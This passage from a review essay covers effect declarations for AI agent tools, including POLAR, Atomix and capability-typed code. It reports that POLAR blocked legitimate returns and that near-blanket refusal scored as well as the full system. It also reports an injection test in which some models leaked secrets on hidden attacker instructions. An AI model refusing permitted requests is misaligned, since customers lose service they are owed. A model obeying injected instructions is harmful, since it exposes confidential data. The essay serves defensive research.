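where R is what the tool requires, E is what it produces, ρ is a risk label and k is an optional cost. Software compares the contracts with the current state of the task and shows the model only the tools that can run now and lead toward the goal. E is broader than "effect" as used so far, because it includes information the agent gains. A calendar search produces an event's identifier without changing the calendar.

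A language model drafts the contracts from a tool's name, description, schema, documentation and *traces*, which are records of the state before and after a call. When Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the contracts from documentation, the software showed the correct next tool in 84.1 percent of 283 steps, compared with all of them when it used traces. For example, the documentation described the calendar search as returning a list of events, and several models wrote that into the contract, but the next tool in the task needed a specific identifier.

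The benchmark has 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks. Four models succeeded 77.5 percent of the time when they saw all the tools, 98.0 percent with learned contracts and 99.0 percent with handwritten ones. These results partly reflect the setup, because the traces mostly came from correct solutions in the same benchmark, and the software showed the models only one tool per step, giving them few chances to make a mistake.

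The contracts' risk labels were much less accurate. On average, the models chose correctly between low, medium and high risk for 63 percent of tools from the name alone and 67 percent with the documentation. These labels matter most for destructive calls but were among the least reliable parts of the contract, and Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend that people review them. Traces may not help much here either, because a log of uneventful calls to a heater contains no information about the risk to nearby curtains.

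### Blocking calls with no way back

POLAR decides whether a call may go ahead. Somebody first writes an *ontology*, a formal catalogue of how each tool's effect can be reversed. Before a call that changes something, the software searches the catalogue for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and gives each step a score:

- An exact reversal scores w, the catalogue writer's confidence in the entry (at most 1).
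- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds at the moment and 0 otherwise.
- A reversal with a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores w × (1 − loss).
- An action that uses something up for good scores 0.
- An action with an effect outside the system scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence is its lowest step:

```
φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π
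```

The software blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. For example, two steps that score 1.00 and 0.81 give 0.81, so the call goes ahead. Adding a step that scores 0 would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in three simulated customer service settings. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop setting, most models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items, which are irreversible but which customers legitimately ask for.

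Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with the ontology. In a side experiment, the researchers removed nearly every entry that could supply a way to undo an action, so the software blocked almost everything. The one model they tested this way, Qwen3-8B, gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the full ontology. Presumably the right outcome of many airline tasks is to change nothing, so a system can score better by refusing often. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an advantage over blanket refusal, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

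### Holding back the email until the trip is booked

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use declarations to decide when an effect becomes final. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Suppose an agent books a holiday:

1. It reserves a hotel, a flight and a car. Atomix makes the reservations right away, because it can cancel them.
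2. It sends a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email back and returns a message that it is in the queue.
3. If every step succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If one fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

Under this approach, each tool needs a short piece of code that names the resources the tool touches, classifies its effect and provides a way to undo that effect where one exists. In the email test, the code was 17 lines long.

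The researchers tried to send 500 emails from tasks that later failed or turned out to be invalid. Atomix blocked all of them, and in a parallel test it delivered all 500 valid emails. Without transactions, all 500 invalid emails went out. A common alternative, which lets every action run and compensates afterward, let out 400, because a sent email can't be unsent.

The protection depends on the declaration being correct. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong effect class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

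Atomix also helped agents recover from faults. When 30 percent of calls failed in a set of shop tasks, agents cleanly completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 percent) with Atomix, compared with 0 to 7 percent with six of the alternatives. With another alternative, which restores saved checkpoints, they completed 16 of 30, so Atomix had no clear advantage over it there. But the checkpoint method let 200 of the 500 invalid emails go out.

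Atomix would delay switching on a heater, as it would delay sending an email, until the rest of the task is settled. This would prevent the heater from running because of a plan the agent has since abandoned. It would not prevent the heater from running while covered by a blanket, unless somebody added a check for that.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write a short program instead of individual tool calls, and a compiler checks the program before it runs. The check relies on *capabilities*, values that a program must hold to affect anything outside itself, such as a file or a network connection. In the language they use, Scala 3, a function's type records which capabilities the function uses. For example, a function that writes some text to the file `f` has this type:

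```
String ->{f} Unit
```

*LACUNA* (2026) describes a function's type as a whitelist of what the function may invoke. For example, a function that only converts text to capitals has no capability in its type.

Odersky and colleagues use this to protect secrets. Their system wraps confidential data so that the agent can process it only with functions that have no capabilities. The agent can have a trusted model summarize a confidential contract, but the compiler rejects any program that would send the text elsewhere.

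Two models each went through 131 trials, and most trials contained hidden instructions from an attacker or a direct request for secrets. Neither model revealed any secret with the wrapping. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing programs did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. Success in simulated customer service rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points compared with ordinary tool calls, and success at repairing software fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent.

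This approach has an advantage over the other designs because the compiler enforces the declaration on any code the agent writes. The guarantee doesn't cover outside programs that the agent starts, and it holds only if the underlying library was written without mistakes.

A type also contains less information than the other declarations, because it limits what the code can access but doesn't describe the consequences. In the airline test, the type of `cancelReservation` shows that it takes an identifier and returns a reservation, but not whether the customer gets a refund. Similarly, a type that lets a program operate the heater doesn't prevent it from doing so when the heater is under a blanket. This is a limit of the method rather than a defect, since Odersky and colleagues don't aim to prevent logical errors by the agent.

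### Who writes the declarations, and who checks them

Semantic web services failed partly because nobody wanted to write the descriptions. The same could happen to effect declarations, but the new ones are much smaller. Kovalenko and Redchych's take one effect type, one flag and a resource pattern per tool, which they consider little work. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of shared code and then a few hundred for an airline or a shop, which is about as long as the schemas they replace. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 62 percent of the tools change nothing, so a single label is enough for them.

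Software can also help write effect declarations, for instance by running a tool on a test copy and comparing the states before and after. The judgments that software can't make take the most effort, and there is little evidence of how much. Kang and colleagues did not measure how long their ontology took to write.

A false declaration is more serious than a missing one. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, an unknown tool gets the most cautious class, but a tool wrongly marked R1 runs without confirmation. Similarly, POLAR may approve a call if its catalogue lists a way to reverse the call but omits an irreversible side effect. Declarations can also become false when a server's owner changes what a tool does without updating its declaration.

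The best protection is probably to require evidence for any label that leads an agent to take fewer precautions. A tool's owner could run the call and its undo on a test copy after every update, and withdraw the label if the copy doesn't return to its original state. This test would have caught the problem with Git merges if it had included a merge. It would also have to include a change made by a colleague between the call and the undo.

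Some effects depend on circumstances that no author can know in advance, but a declaration can state a condition instead of a fixed answer. POLAR already checks some conditions against the current database, and Waghmare and Sufi's rules can require a confirmed backup. Either could easily include "restorable unless a merge is in progress" or a requirement that the heater's grille be clear. If no sensor or person can confirm a condition, the software has to treat it as unmet and either refuse or ask.

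### Longer prompts and too many questions

Most of these designs keep the declarations out of the model's prompt, so they largely avoid the drawbacks of longer tool descriptions. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's tests, the contracts cut the text per task by 90 percent, from 26,172 to 2,528 tokens (the units of text that models process), by hiding 99 irrelevant tools from the model.

Keeping the declaration from the model also has a drawback: an agent that doesn't know a call is irreversible can't plan around it, and learns of the problem only when the software blocks it. POLAR then replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal, which gives the agent little information to act on. Adding a one-word class to each description would take very little space, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test whether models would use it.

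Approval requests are the harder problem. Odersky and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmations and tend to ignore them. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by counting how often different rules would have triggered an approval request in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The agents made 8,761 calls in the 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Rule | Approval requests without an attack | Attack actions stopped, of 29 |
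|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes would have interrupted more than one call in five. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, 651 would have had at least one interruption. Asking about every write would have been no worse for the user. The classes did stop 11 more attack actions, but all 11 were stopped because visiting a web page counted as a possible leak of private data, not because of any finer judgment about what the agent could undo.

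These counts may overstate the nuisance because 1,819 of the 1,904 requests came from customer service simulations, where the agent's instructions often require it to confirm a change with the customer anyway. Some of the requests would therefore have repeated a question the customer had just answered.

Finer labels alone are unlikely to reduce the number of questions much. Reducing the number of calls that require a question would help more, for example by saving a copy before each edit, delaying emails for a few minutes or letting the agent spend small sums from a fixed budget. When Waghmare and Sufi added simulated backups, only one of the 1,904 requests disappeared, because the recorded runs without an attack contained just one qualifying file edit. Backups would presumably spare a coding agent's user far more questions, since coding agents edit files frequently.
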